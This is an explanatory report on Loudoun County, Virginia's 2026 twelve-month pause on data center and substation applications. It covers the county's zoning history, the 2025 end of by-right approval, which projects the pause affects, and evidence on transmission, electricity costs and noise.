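# Loudoun County's one-year moratorium on data center applications

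## What is Data Center Alley, and how does the county decide what gets built?

In November 2026 the Board of Supervisors of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to suspend applications for new data centers and electrical substations for twelve months while it rewrites its rules. Seven of the nine elected supervisors voted in favor, one voted against and one abstained, according to EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación de nuevos* (2026). The county is about 22 miles west of Washington, D.C., and the area around Ashburn, in its eastern half, has the world's densest concentration of data centers. County officials began marketing the cluster as Data Center Alley in 2008.

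### What a data center contains

A data center is a building that houses computer servers, along with their power supply, cooling equipment and diesel generators in case the grid fails. Websites, email and cloud software run on these servers. The servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling has to run whenever they do. Modern data centers are large industrial buildings, and companies increasingly group several on one campus. The industry usually gives a data center's size in megawatts, a measure of power, because electricity limits how many servers a building can run.

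A large data center uses so much electricity that it often needs its own substation, and land to put it on. Virginia's roughly 340 data centers needed about 5,000 megawatts in late 2024, according to *Comprehensive JLARC Study on Data Centers Highlights Positive Impacts to Virginia Economy*, a summary by the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo). That averages about 15 megawatts per data center, and a campus with several data centers needs several times as much. Ordinary street power lines cannot carry such a load. High-voltage transmission lines bring the power in bulk to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the buildings can use.

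Vantage Data Centers' campus in Sterling, southeast of Ashburn, has no grid connection and runs around the clock on natural gas turbines. All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3 after deal to power Sterling* (2026) reports that Vantage uses the turbines because the regional utility, Dominion Energy, could not supply the campus until 2040. Under an agreement reached in the fall of 2026, Dominion is to connect the campus in about two years.

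### Why the industry gathered around Ashburn

The Piedmont Environmental Council's *Data Centers in Loudoun*, a primer from a conservation group that wants tighter limits on the industry, traces the county's cluster of data centers to government spending on fiber-optic cable during the Cold War. In 1992 several network companies set up MAE-East, one of the first internet exchanges, in neighboring Fairfax County. Separate networks connect at an exchange to pass traffic directly to one another. A company with servers near an exchange can reach many networks quickly and cheaply, and each company that moves in gives the next one more reason to come.

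America Online, then a leading internet provider, moved its headquarters to the area in 1996. Loudoun's first data center followed in 1997, and the network company UUNET and the data center operator Equinix built campuses in the same decade. These early companies paid for fiber and power infrastructure that later companies could use. Michael Turner, the vice chair of the Board of Supervisors, said in *Data Center Boom* (Murph, 2026) that the buried cable gave the county the lowest latency (the delay before data arrives) in the world.

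Land and electricity were also cheap. Much of eastern Loudoun was still forest and farmland in the 1990s. Power in Northern Virginia had cost a steady 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for five years, less than in many competing locations, according to a market study by Loudoun's neighbor to the south (Prince William County, 2021). But in August 2022 Dominion told data center companies that it could not expand its transmission lines in Loudoun fast enough to serve some of their new buildings.

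Virginia exempted the data center industry from sales tax in 2008. The exemption saves companies a lot of money because they fill their buildings with expensive equipment. The Piedmont Environmental Council says it cost the state $1.9 billion in the most recent year. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which audits state programs for Virginia's legislature, lists the exemption among the reasons for the region's lead, along with fiber, energy, land and proximity to big customers.

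Zoning also helped. In 2000 the county's zoning administrator, the official who interprets the land-use rules, decided that data centers counted as offices. (Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building* describes this as a county vote, but Murph and the Piedmont Environmental Council attribute it to the administrator.) From then on, a company could build a data center wherever the rules allowed an office building, with no public hearing. In 2014 the board wrote this into law, making data centers a permitted use in 5 of the county's 41 zoning districts. Some of that land was in office parks that planners had meant to sit among houses. The board ended permitted-use status for most new projects in March 2025.

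It is hard to say how much of the growth came from zoning. Data Center Frontier's *Loudoun County Passes New Rules to Limit Data Center Growth* calls approval without hearings a key enabler, and the average number of new data centers rose from 6 a year to 14 after 2014. But cloud computing grew rapidly in the same period and would have increased demand under any rules. Supervisors also approved a good deal of the expansion themselves, granting 38 rezonings explicitly for data centers over the past decade and another 36 that left the possibility open.

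### How large the cluster is

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is about 250 data centers in Loudoun County, some of them still under construction. EcoPortal reported 245 operating or under construction in November 2026, while Tom's Hardware reported more than 250 that August. The later figure is smaller, so growth doesn't explain the difference. The two sources probably counted different things. FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects* mentions 23 data centers that were in development but not yet built, and including even a few of those would bring the total above 250. An earlier study for the county found 162 data centers with building permits in 2023.

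Floor area is less certain. Murph puts Data Center Alley at 51 million square feet, or 885 football fields. The same figure circulated in 2024 as the total for all of Northern Virginia, which includes several other counties. Murph's figure may describe the whole region, in which case Data Center Alley itself is smaller.

Electricity demand in Loudoun County passed 1,000 megawatts in 2018 and reached 5,330 in 2025, according to the Piedmont Environmental Council. The 2025 figure is roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors and nearly a quarter of Dominion's load in Virginia. It is also slightly higher than the 5,000 megawatts that JLARC attributed to all of the state's data centers a year earlier. Because the county figure includes homes and shops, Loudoun's data centers must draw somewhat less than that, though still several thousand megawatts.

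Only regional figures are available for comparison with the rest of the world. Northern Virginia had 13 percent of the world's reported data center capacity, and 25 percent of the capacity in the Americas, when JLARC studied the industry in 2024. It is the world's largest data center market. Murph's article repeats a common claim that up to 70 percent of daily internet traffic passes through the region. Traffic and capacity are different, but 70 percent of traffic is hard to reconcile with 13 percent of capacity, so the JLARC figure is safer to rely on.

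### The plan, the ordinance and the people who apply them

Loudoun controls building through two documents, the comprehensive plan and the zoning ordinance. The comprehensive plan sets out how the board would like land to develop over the next 20 years. It sorts the county into "place types", such as Suburban Mixed Use, and describes what belongs in each. The plan is not legally binding, but the zoning ordinance turns it into binding rules for each parcel.

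The ordinance assigns every parcel to a district and sets whether and how each use is allowed there. If data centers are a by-right use in a district, staff must approve any that meets the written rules. If they are a special exception use, the owner needs the board's permission for each project. The ordinance prohibits data centers in all other districts. It also sets standards for the buildings, including façade design.

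The ordinance is supposed to carry out the plan, so some changes to it have to start with the plan. Loudoun Wildlife (2026), a local conservation group, says this is why the county is amending both in its current work on data centers. A "conditional use" in the plan is a special exception in the ordinance. Revisions on this scale are rare. Turner has pointed out that the plan went unchanged from 2001 to 2019 and that the ordinance had no matching update from 2003 to 2023, a period that covers most of the industry's growth in the county.

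County planning staff review every application. Requests for a special exception or a rezoning also go to the Planning Commission, which holds a public hearing and makes a recommendation to the Board of Supervisors. The board has the final vote, but Virginia follows Dillon's Rule, a doctrine under which a county has only the powers that the state has granted it.

### One building, two routes

Imagine a company that wants to put up a two-story data center of 250,000 square feet on 20 acres next to an office park.

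A company files an administrative application if its land lies in a district where data centers are a by-right use, or if its project is grandfathered, meaning that it was far enough along in 2025 to keep the old rules. The main application is a site plan, a set of drawings that shows where the building, its equipment and its driveways will go. Loudoun County's *Zoning Ordinance* (2024) requires the company to include whatever information staff need to check the project against the data center standards. Staff check the drawings against each rule, and if the façade falls short, the company redraws it and submits it again. Once everything conforms, the county must approve the application, as it explained in a notice to residents who had asked why so many data centers were going up. Neither the Planning Commission nor the board reviews the application. A neighbor who thinks the building is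 too close to her house has no hearing where she can object, and her objection would not change the result if the building met the required distance.

If a data center on the same land needs a special exception, as most new proposals have since March 2025, the company has to file a legislative application. The county then decides whether the building should be there at all. Staff assess the proposal and compare it with the comprehensive plan. The Planning Commission holds a hearing, where the neighbor can speak, and sends the board a recommendation. The board holds its own hearing and then votes. It can approve the building, approve it with conditions such as thicker screening or a greater distance from the houses, or reject it, even if the design meets every written standard.

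If the district does not allow data centers at all, the company needs a rezoning, which moves the land into a different district. A rezoning is also a legislative application, with the same hearings and final vote. The owner often offers "proffers", which are promises about the project that become binding once the board accepts them.

The legislative route is slow as well as uncertain. The Piedmont Environmental Council's calendar for summer and fall 2026 listed four data center proposals, three of which were still before the Planning Commission. One of the four had a case number from 2023 and the others had numbers from 2024. If those numbers reflect when the companies applied, the proposals had been waiting about two to three years.

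After the board approves a data center, the company still has to file a site plan, which staff check against the ordinance and any conditions the board attached. Every new data center goes through this administrative review, but only some also need a legislative vote. Approval can give the owner a vested right, a legal protection against later zoning changes.

A project can combine the routes. In early 2022, Vantage applied to build 354,502 square feet in Sterling on 18 acres, 17 of which already had industrial zoning. A few months later, the company asked for a rezoning and for a special exception that would let it build 803,085 square feet. It received both. Murph describes the data center as built by right, although the larger size needed a special exception.

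If the imaginary building needs a new electrical substation, the Board of Supervisors decides on that as well. The board doesn't control the transmission lines that feed the substation, because the State Corporation Commission, Virginia's utility regulator, approves their routes. In June 2026 the commission approved an overhead line through an Ashburn neighborhood whose residents had fought it for a year. Even with every county approval, the building's owner could still wait years for Dominion to connect it.

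## What did the board decide in November 2026, and what does the pause cover?

The Board of Supervisors adopted the pause on November 17, 2026. It stops work on legislative applications for data centers and substations, meaning those that need a board vote. Staff can still approve administrative applications, such as site plans, and companies can keep building projects that are already approved. The pause covers most new proposals because most new data centers have needed a special exception since March 2025.

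### The vote

ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок* (2026), a Russian summary of a report by the trade outlet Datacenter Dynamics, gives the same 7-1-1 tally as EcoPortal. Neither article names the supervisor who voted no or the one who abstained, or gives any supervisor's reasons. EcoPortal reports that the board's stated purpose is to give the county time to finish revising its data center policies and regulations.

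The best record of the argument for a pause comes from Juli Briskman, the Democratic supervisor for the Algonkian district, who proposed one in July. w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026) reports that she called data centers an increasingly important part of the local economy but objected to their "unchecked sprawl". She said residents had "basically been begging us" to act, according to News From The States' *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes* (2026). She told the Virginia Mercury, in an article the Royal Examiner also carried, that she wanted to stop and listen to the community while the county worked on its remaining standards. Briskman was discussing a broader proposal four months before the November vote, and her colleagues may have had other reasons for voting yes.

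At the November meeting, a representative of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, argued against the pause. The representative warned the board that an abrupt change of course would create uncertainty, provoke lawsuits and disrupt investment plans, ServerNews reports. The coalition also expected harm to employment, according to EcoPortal.

### Twelve months or ten?

The board backdated the twelve-month pause to September 15, 2026, so about ten months remained when the supervisors voted. This is why news reports gave different lengths. *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026) gave the full length, while *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026) gave the time remaining.

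The start date probably comes from the July motion, in which the board directed staff to return on September 15 with an agenda item establishing a pause. The board voted two months later but kept the earlier date. The pause therefore applies to a company that filed in October, before the board had approved it. If staff kept reviewing applications until the vote, though, the backdating had little effect on applicants, and the real delay is closer to ten months than twelve.

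The pause ends in September 2027 unless the board lifts it sooner. Voltgrid News' *Loudoun County Sued for $334M Over Data Center, Substation Denials* (2026) links to the outlet's earlier story on the vote, whose headline gives the pause's length as "up to 12 months". That wording allows an early end, and the July motion tied the pause to the rewrite of the zoning standards, which the county then hoped to finish in spring 2027. But that July target is weak evidence of what the board will do, so September 2027 is the safer date to plan around.

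ServerNews reports that the county will need several more months after the pause ends to work through the backlog of applications, which would push some decisions into late 2027 or early 2028.

### What the county has stopped doing

ServerNews reports that the county has stopped accepting new applications, while EcoPortal reports that the board suspended the processing of legislative applications. The difference matters most to companies that had already applied by November, because their applications would still be moving toward a hearing if the county had only stopped accepting new ones.

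EcoPortal's version is more likely to be correct. Its article links to the county's notice of the decision and specifies which type of application the board suspended. Cornfield likewise describes a delay in approvals. Even ServerNews's account fits this reading better, because if the county had stopped taking new applications but kept working on old ones, its backlog would be shrinking by September 2027 and it wouldn't need extra months to clear it. The July motion also called for a pause on processing, according to *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a summary of moratoria around Washington by the law firm Venable.

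The pause almost certainly freezes pending applications as well as new ones. It is less clear whether the county will still accept new filings during the pause. If it does, filing early might secure a better place in the queue, but staff would not begin the review any sooner.

ServerNews counts 33 active applications. Ten are for data centers alone, and another 10 combine a data center with a substation. Twelve are for substations with some purpose besides grid reliability, and one is for a substation that serves reliability alone. In total, 23 applications include a substation and 20 include a data center. Much of what the board has put on hold is therefore electrical equipment, some of which may be meant for buildings the county has already approved.

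Some of these applications may be old enough to be grandfathered. According to *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*, an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, the board's 2025 grandfathering resolution covered both legislative and administrative applications filed before February 12, 2025. But grandfathered applications still need a board vote where the older rules required one, so a rezoning request from 2024 appears to be frozen like any other.

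### What can continue

The pause does not affect data centers that are already running or projects that have all their county approvals, including those under construction. Loudoun County said in an older notice that some data centers are based on a past board decision, such as a rezoning, and that the board cannot interfere with vested rights. Staff can keep reviewing site plans for these projects.

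Briskman's original proposal, as w.media described it in July, would also have paused site plans. According to Venable, County Attorney Leo Rogers warned the board that a pause probably could not cover applications that staff approve administratively. The resolution the board passed in November applies only to legislative applications.

High-voltage transmission lines are also outside the pause because, as Venable's *Powering Data Center Growth* (2026) notes, the state approves them. The State Corporation Commission could therefore approve a new line through Loudoun while the county delayed the substation at the end of it.

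### Four projects under the pause

Suppose a company buys land in a district that prohibits data centers and applies for a rezoning in January 2027. Under the pause, the staff review and hearings cannot start until September 2027, about eight months later. Staff will then also have older applications to handle, and rezonings were already slow before the pause.

The county may also have adopted its new standards by the time staff start reviewing the application. The company would then probably have to meet rules it couldn't have seen when it planned the project. It may prefer to wait for the final text before paying for detailed designs, even if the county accepts its application in January.

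A company whose land is already in a suitable district doesn't need a rezoning, but it does need a special exception unless its project is grandfathered. The board has suspended special exceptions as well.

A second company filed a site plan in January 2025 for a by-right data center 800 feet from the nearest residential area. The plan met the February 12 deadline, so the old rules still apply to the project, and staff can review and approve it during the pause.

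Schneider and Stolley (2025), two land-use lawyers, explain that the county did not grandfather applications within 500 feet of residential areas. If the same building stood 400 feet from one, it would need a special exception and would have to wait.

Grandfathered projects can still be built by right, but Vice Chair Michael Turner told Murph that a substantive design change sends a project to the board. Before November, a company that wanted a much larger building could go through hearings and seek the board's approval. Now it would have to build the original design or hold the new one until after the pause.

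Grandfathering may not last. Two supervisors, Briskman and Laura Tekrony, want to require hearings and a board vote for the 23 unbuilt grandfathered projects, but the board postponed that decision to get legal advice, FOX 5 DC reported. If the board agreed to the change before September 2027, those projects would need legislative approval while the county was not processing such applications.

A third company has approval for several data centers on one campus and needs a substation to power them. It can continue with the buildings, but its substation application is frozen if the board has not yet approved it. The company could finish the buildings in 2027 without a grid connection.

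The freeze on substation applications can delay approved data centers that the pause does not otherwise affect. The size of this effect is uncertain because ServerNews does not report how many of the 12 frozen applications would serve such projects. Some companies could generate their own electricity, as Vantage does with gas turbines in Sterling, but this is an expensive substitute for a grid connection, and the county is also reviewing its rules on onsite power.

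Quantum Park LLC and Ox LLC are suing the county for $334 million for denying their projects, citing a strained grid, according to Voltgrid News. The company in this example has had its application frozen rather than denied, so if it sued during the pause, it would have to challenge the suspension itself.

**A reliability substation.** Suppose Dominion Energy wants a substation to relieve overloaded equipment that serves homes, shops and existing data centers. The substation needs the board's approval, so the pause applies by default. But EcoPortal reports that the board may consider exceptions for legislative applications related to grid reliability. If Dominion persuaded the supervisors to grant one, the project would go through the usual hearings, and the board could still reject it.

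Only one of the 33 active applications is purely for reliability. Substations with more than one purpose will be harder to decide. For example, the owner of a substation that would supply a new campus and also take load off an overloaded line nearby could argue that it is "related to" reliability. Several of the 12 mixed-purpose substations could qualify if the supervisors accept that argument. If they require reliability to be the only purpose, the exception will help almost none of the current applicants.

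## How did the county go from automatic approval to a pause?

The November 2026 vote came four years after the supervisors first decided to limit where data centers could go. For most of that time, the majority wanted to move the industry away from homes rather than stop it.

### The first limits

w.media traces the effort to Juli Briskman, who proposed a remapping project in 2021 and began the county's Data Center Standards and Locations initiative the next year. On September 20, 2022, the board adopted most of the recommendations of its Transportation and Land Use Committee. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County, Virginia, Board Revises Data Center Policies and Regulations* (2022) lists the main ones. The county would bar data centers from three place types: suburban mixed use, suburban neighborhood and suburban compact neighborhood. It would also write standards for building design and for the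 distance between data centers and existing or planned homes. Data centers already in those areas could stay.

These were instructions to staff, so the rules did not change that night. The county first had to amend the comprehensive plan, which McGuireWoods expected to take 12 to 18 months, and then the zoning ordinance. Meanwhile, a company with land in a by-right district could keep filing site plans.

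The board rejected the committee's recommendation to change the conversion process for the Route 28 tax district, where a 1972 zoning ordinance still applies, and asked staff to look for an alternative. This mattered in 2026, when Amazon tried to build data centers under that ordinance.

### The end of by-right development

By early 2024 some residents were asking for a moratorium, but Loudoun County said it had no legal power to impose one. Instead, on February 6, 2024, the board approved a two-phase plan to amend the comprehensive plan and the zoning ordinance together, according to *Loudoun Board of Supervisors passes data center zoning amendments* (Northcott, 2025). Phase 1 would decide where data centers would be allowed and who approved them, and Phase 2 would set detailed standards.

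In July 2024 the board voted to pursue ending by-right data center development. McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County, Va., Moves to Restrict Data Center Development* gives the original schedule, with a Planning Commission review in September and a board hearing in December. The board held its hearing on February 12, 2025, about two months late.

On March 18, 2025, the supervisors voted 7-2 to require a special exception for every new data center in the districts that had allowed them by right. They also amended the comprehensive plan to make data centers a conditional use where they had been a core or complementary use.

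The board went further in the county's Urban Employment areas, redesignating them as Urban Transit Centers, a place type where the plan does not envision data centers. Supervisor Kristen Umstattd proposed keeping the old designation and considering data centers there case by case. Only two other supervisors voted with her, according to the county administrator's record of the votes, *Action Report of the March 18, 2025, Board of Supervisors Business Meeting* (Hemstreet, 2025).

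Several members of the majority still valued the industry. Janney (2025) reports in *Loudoun County supervisors shake up data center regulations* that Matthew Letourneau said he appreciated the revenue and had consistently supported data centers in suitable places, but that many were in unsuitable ones. Sylvia Glass said the change let the board make thoughtful decisions about what to build. Board chair Phyllis Randall described a "handshake agreement" under which supervisors approved data centers as long as developers kept them away from homes and scenic corridors. She said some developers got this right and urged the industry to police the others.

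Randall also described how the tax argument had stopped working. When she first joined the board, she could usually satisfy residents who complained by calling them and telling them how much data centers lowered their tax rate. Now, she said, they told her they didn't care, and some offered to pay more if construction stopped. This is the clearest account any member of the majority gave of how the politics had changed, and it came more than a year before the pause, although people who write to a supervisor are not a representative sample of the county.

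Umstattd, a Democrat, and Caleb Kershner, a Republican, voted no. Umstattd objected to taking by-right opportunities away from companies that had invested in the county and reminded her colleagues how much revenue those companies brought in. Kershner said some landowners had spent millions of dollars relying on the old rules and would lose some of it. He called the new process "Loudoun County Zoning roulette" because businesses of every kind would now worry that the board might change the rules on them. He predicted the industry would eventually leave, though perhaps not for nine years or more.

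In March 2025, the county voted to stop guaranteeing approval for data centers that met its written rules. Companies could still apply, as Data Center Dynamics' *Officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, axe by-right data centers* noted at the time. *Loudoun County, Virginia, Eliminates By-Right Data Center Development* (Schneider and Stolley, 2025) likewise said that an avenue for approval still existed. Some 2026 reports wrongly call this change a moratorium. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*, for example, describes 23 projects as grandfathered before a moratorium took effect. The county did not suspend applications until November 2026.

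### Which projects kept the old rules

The new rules caused little controversy at the March meeting. Most public comments about data centers concerned the grandfathering resolution, which would exempt projects already under review. Northcott counted 13 speakers for grandfathering and eight against, even though the Piedmont Environmental Council and State Senator Russet Perry had urged residents to oppose it. Supporters said companies that had invested in good faith deserved certainty. Perry objected that the exempted projects would go ahead without hearings or public input.

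The resolution passed 5-4. Besides the February 12, 2025, cutoff and the 500-foot distance from homes, it requires owners to pursue approval "diligently" and not to modify their projects substantially. McGuireWoods reports that increasing floor area by more than 5 percent counts as substantial. Some supervisors wanted a stricter limit, but the board left that question for Phase 2.

The cutoff for applications was the date of the public hearing. Kershner proposed moving it to March 18, which would have protected companies that filed in the five weeks between the hearing and the vote. Only Umstattd supported him. A later cutoff would have rewarded companies for rushing to apply after they learned what the board was considering.

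Letourneau won an amendment that loosens the distance condition by letting a company revise an administrative application to meet the 500-foot standard and still qualify for the old rules. A company that had planned a data center 400 feet from a house could qualify by moving the building a little over 100 feet. The amendment first passed 8-1. Two weeks later Laura TeKrony, who had voted for it, told the board that it allowed revisions to applications that broke the 500-foot rule, and her colleagues let her change her vote to no.

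Briskman tried to remove the protection for administrative applications altogether, which would have sent by-right projects to hearings, but she lost 4-5. She, TeKrony, Glass and Vice Chair Michael Turner, who had all backed the end of by-right development, then voted against the whole resolution. Kershner and Umstattd, who had opposed ending it, cast two of the five votes for the exemption, which would have failed without them.

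Turner said the resolution protected 24 applications, but reports from September 2026 refer to 23 unbuilt projects. One project may have opened or dropped out in between, or the counts may be based on different definitions.

### A line around the Transition Policy Area

The board approved the Phase 2 work plan on September 16, 2025, with eight votes in favor. *Loudoun BOS approves Phase 2 of data center plan* (Clifton, 2025) gives the tally as 8-0-1 but also reports that Umstattd opposed the motion. Staff expected a final vote in December 2026 and warned that extra work could delay it until 2027. By summer 2026, the target was spring 2027.

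At the same meeting, the supervisors asked for a policy to keep data centers out of most of the Transition Policy Area, a lower-density belt between the suburbs and the rural part of the county. The policy would still allow them in the area's two industrial place types. TeKrony called this "a hard line" and said an earlier proposal would have allowed 56 million square feet of data centers south of Route 50. In February 2025, the whole county had about 46 million square feet built or with a building permit.

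The proposed Spring Valley Technology Park soon tested the policy. It would put 12 data centers with up to 3.25 million square feet, and three substations, on 325 acres in the Transition Policy Area. The owner needed a rezoning from large-lot residential to industrial use. Cury reports in *Planning Commission Recommends Denial of Spring Valley Data Center Proposal* that on July 23, 2026, the Planning Commission voted 6-0, with three members absent, to recommend that the board deny the proposal.

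Staff had also recommended denial. Some of the buildings would be up to 100 feet tall, more than double the height the plan anticipates there. Antonio Calabrese, the applicant's lawyer, argued that the large site left room for more screening than data centers usually have and that nobody on the ground would see or hear the campus. Nearly 50 people spoke, and all but one opposed the project. Several commissioners said it was well designed but in the wrong place.

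The commission's vote was not a final rejection, and the pause now covers the case if the supervisors had not decided it by November 17. The county did not need a pause to stop this project, though, because the board can always refuse a rezoning.

### Amazon and the university campus

A site in Ashburn posed a different problem, because Amazon argued that it could build there without the board's permission. In March 2026 the company paid about $427 million for George Washington University's 111-acre Virginia Science and Technology Campus. The university could stay for up to five years.

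The purchase surprised the county. Buddy Rizer, its economic development director, said he had spent four or five months trying to get a meeting with the university about rumors of a sale, according to WTOP's *Loudoun County will fight to keep Amazon data center off just-sold GW*. Rizer, who had brought the data center industry to Loudoun, still called it a financial "godsend" but said this land was too close to houses and lacked the necessary electrical infrastructure. He said the county had tried for 20 years to keep data centers off Route 7, and that Amazon would need the board's approval and probably wouldn't get the votes.

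On July 28, Amazon filed a site plan for four two-story data centers totaling more than 800,000 square feet. *Amazon data center campus plan for Ashburn hits Loudoun opposition* (JoJack, 2026) explains that the campus is in the Route 28 tax district, so the 1972 ordinance applies to it. In 2000, the county interpreted that ordinance to treat data centers as offices. If that interpretation still held, Amazon could build data centers wherever the ordinance allowed offices, regardless of the 2025 vote.

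Briskman said she would fight the proposal "every step of the way". On July 30, at Rizer's request, Zoning Administrator Teresa Miller issued an opinion that the 2000 policy was obsolete. If Miller was right, Amazon could not rely on the policy to avoid a board vote.

Amazon dropped the plan in October (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). That avoided a long legal battle but left Miller's opinion untested. Another landowner in the Route 28 district could still make Amazon's argument, and the pause would not block a site plan that qualified as by-right.

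The episode gives mixed evidence on Kershner's warnings. A year after the board ended by-right development, one of the industry's largest companies still spent $427 million on land in the county. But within five months of the purchase, the zoning administrator rejected an interpretation that had stood for 26 years, which is the kind of uncertainty he described.

### From a study to a pause

On July 22, 2026, the day before the Spring Valley hearing, the board voted 6-1 for Briskman's motion to have staff prepare a pause. The county attorney had warned the supervisors that Virginia law rarely allows moratoria, but other localities in the state were already trying them. Fluvanna County had adopted one in September 2025, and Chesapeake approved an eight-month pause around the time of Loudoun's vote.

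Briskman and TeKrony's proposal to end grandfathering for the 23 unbuilt projects came before the board on September 1. Nicole Riley of the Data Center Coalition told the supervisors that the uncertainty could damage the county's reputation with businesses, and other industry supporters warned of a legal battle. The board deferred the proposal to October 6, FOX 5 DC reported. It is unclear whether the supervisors voted on it on October 6.

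On September 15 the board advanced a twelve-month pause on new projects (Yurrita, 2026, *Loudoun County supervisors advance 12-month data center moratorium*). The final version followed two months later.

### Why a majority supported a pause

The current board's term runs from 2024 through 2027, so no regular election came between the March 2025 and November 2026 votes. If its membership stayed the same, at least three of the five supervisors who had voted for grandfathering also voted for the pause. Those votes do not necessarily conflict, because the pause does not apply to by-right projects. A supervisor could protect companies that had relied on the old rules and still want to delay proposals with no guarantee of approval.

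In support of her July motion, Briskman argued that the industry had grown with little oversight, before anyone had studied its full effects. She acknowledged that data center taxes had helped the county fully fund its schools and build a $16 million crisis center, but said the county had "become fiscally over reliant on data centers", according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes on data center* (2026). Supervisors on both sides of the 2025 debate had treated the revenue as a benefit, but Briskman now described the county's dependence on it as a risk.

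Her reasons don't fully explain why a majority supported the pause, because she had been pressing for limits since 2021 and needed colleagues who had been more cautious. The delay to Phase 2 may have helped her, since without a pause the board would have had to keep deciding applications until at least spring 2027 under standards it already planned to replace. Amazon's purchase of the campus in March may also have persuaded some supervisors that the 2025 rules had gaps. Amazon filed its site plan six days after the July vote, so the plan can't explain that vote, but the dispute was still going on when the board advanced the pause in September.

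## What harms do residents and supervisors point to, and what does the evidence show?

People who want tighter limits on data centers complain about power lines, electricity bills, noise, diesel exhaust, water use and lost land. Most of these complaints can be checked against *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. Its staff gathered utility and permit records, interviewed residents and companies, and hired an energy consultant to model the grid. The study covers the whole state and is now two years old, so it contains little about newer problems such as the gas turbines in Sterling.

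### Electricity demand and power lines

Virginia's electricity demand barely changed from 2006 to 2020. In 2024 JLARC forecast that it would double within ten years, mainly because of data centers, if utilities could supply everyone who asked. *Data Centers and Water Use in the Potomac River Basin* (2026), a fact sheet by ICPRB, the interstate commission that studies the river, estimates that data centers in the basin, most of them in Loudoun, demand about 5,400 megawatts of power.

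The immediate bottleneck in Loudoun has been transmission. After its 2022 warning, Dominion Energy stopped connecting new data center load in the county for three months, then added it in small steps. JLARC reported that Dominion expected to resolve the shortage in 2025, which now looks optimistic given the 2040 date the utility later gave Vantage. In July 2024, Dominion warned that new large connections anywhere in its transmission zone would take 12 to 36 months longer than before.

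The remedy is more transmission lines, which many residents also oppose. In December 2023, PJM, the regional grid operator, had $3.5 billion of proposed transmission projects in Virginia, mostly to serve data centers, and wanted them running by June 2027. JLARC doubted they would be ready by then because major lines often take five to seven years. Slides posted by Central Pines, a regional council in North Carolina, list three new 500-kilovolt lines into Loudoun, with 2028 as the earliest date. Each could carry about 2,100 megawatts.

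According to the same slides, a transmission line needs a strip of land 100 to 180 feet wide, or roughly 12 to 22 acres per mile. The complaint about lines is therefore well founded, although a homeowner affected by a line may live far from the data centers that made it necessary.

### Who pays for the lines and power plants

A utility sorts its customers into classes, such as households and large businesses, and divides its costs among them. It does this separately for generation (power plants and purchased energy), transmission, and distribution (substations and local wires). Each class is supposed to pay roughly what the utility spends to serve it.

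A distribution substation usually serves one or a few data centers. Dominion's contracts require those customers to make minimum payments that cover the substation's full cost, so households pay little or nothing for it.

Transmission is harder because many customers share the lines. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on transmission and divides it as JLARC's consultant did for Dominion, with 53 percent for households and 18 percent for the class that includes most data centers. The utility then builds a line for new data centers that adds $20 million a year. Because data centers now use more of the system, their class's share rises to 28 percent and the household share falls to 47 percent. (The new shares and the dollar amounts are invented.)

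| Annual transmission cost | Before the line | Line shared among all classes | Line charged only to data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | $53.0 million | $56.4 million | $53.0 million |
| Class with most data centers | $18.0 million | $33.6 million | $38.0 million |
| Other customers | $29.0 million | $30.0 million | $29.0 million |
| Total | $100 million | $120 million | $120 million |

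Households pay a smaller share than before but $3.4 million more in total. With a million households, that is $3.40 each per year.

JLARC found that data centers were paying their full cost of service in 2024, but that their growth would probably still raise other customers' bills. The first finding is the industry's best answer to the complaint about bills. But the current method of dividing costs was not designed for a few very large customers who need a lot of new equipment at once.

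JLARC estimated that by 2040 data center growth would add $14 a month to a Dominion household's bill if utilities met half of the forecast demand, and $33 to $37 if they met all of it. The estimate is for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and paid about $90 a month for generation and transmission in 2023. The projected increases are in 2024 dollars and leave out some transmission costs. They are model forecasts, so they don't show how much of a Loudoun family's current bill comes from data centers.

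Data centers could also use less power than utilities build for. Customers pay for new plants and lines over 20 to 40 years, so if a large user closed early, other customers would cover the remaining cost.

State regulators have since acted on part of this problem. In November 2025 the State Corporation Commission created a separate rate class for Dominion customers that need at least 25 megawatts. From January 2027 these customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60 percent of the generation capacity, even if they use less. These terms reduce the risk of abandoned equipment, but power lines last longer than 14 years. The minimum payments also do not stop data centers from pushing up the price of energy itself when supply is short.

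### Noise

Most of a data center's noise comes from its cooling equipment, including large fans and the compressors in chillers, which work like giant air conditioners. Much of this machinery sits on the roof or beside the building and runs day and night. *Data Center Boom Leads to Noise Disruptions in Loudoun County, Virginia* (2024) reports that Loudoun residents compared the sound to a freight train, a leaf blower and a hovering drone.

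The low-pitched part of the sound causes the most trouble because air absorbs less of it than of high-pitched sound, and it passes more easily through walls and around barriers. A deep hum at 90 hertz has waves about 12 feet long, so an ordinary fence does little to block it.

JLARC reviewed readings from data centers that had drawn complaints and found levels of 40 to 59 decibels, including traffic and all other sound at the site. Loudoun, Fairfax and Prince William counties allow 55 or 60 decibels in residential areas, so most of these sites were within the law. Residents still told JLARC about migraines, poor sleep and trouble concentrating. Those interviews show that some people suffer, but they can't establish how common the symptoms are or whether the noise caused them.

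The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group, used JLARC's figures to argue that large data centers are not much louder than a library or a normal conversation, Broadband Breakfast (2026) reports. The comparison is fair for volume, but data centers hum continuously, and the usual decibel scale was not designed for that kind of sound.

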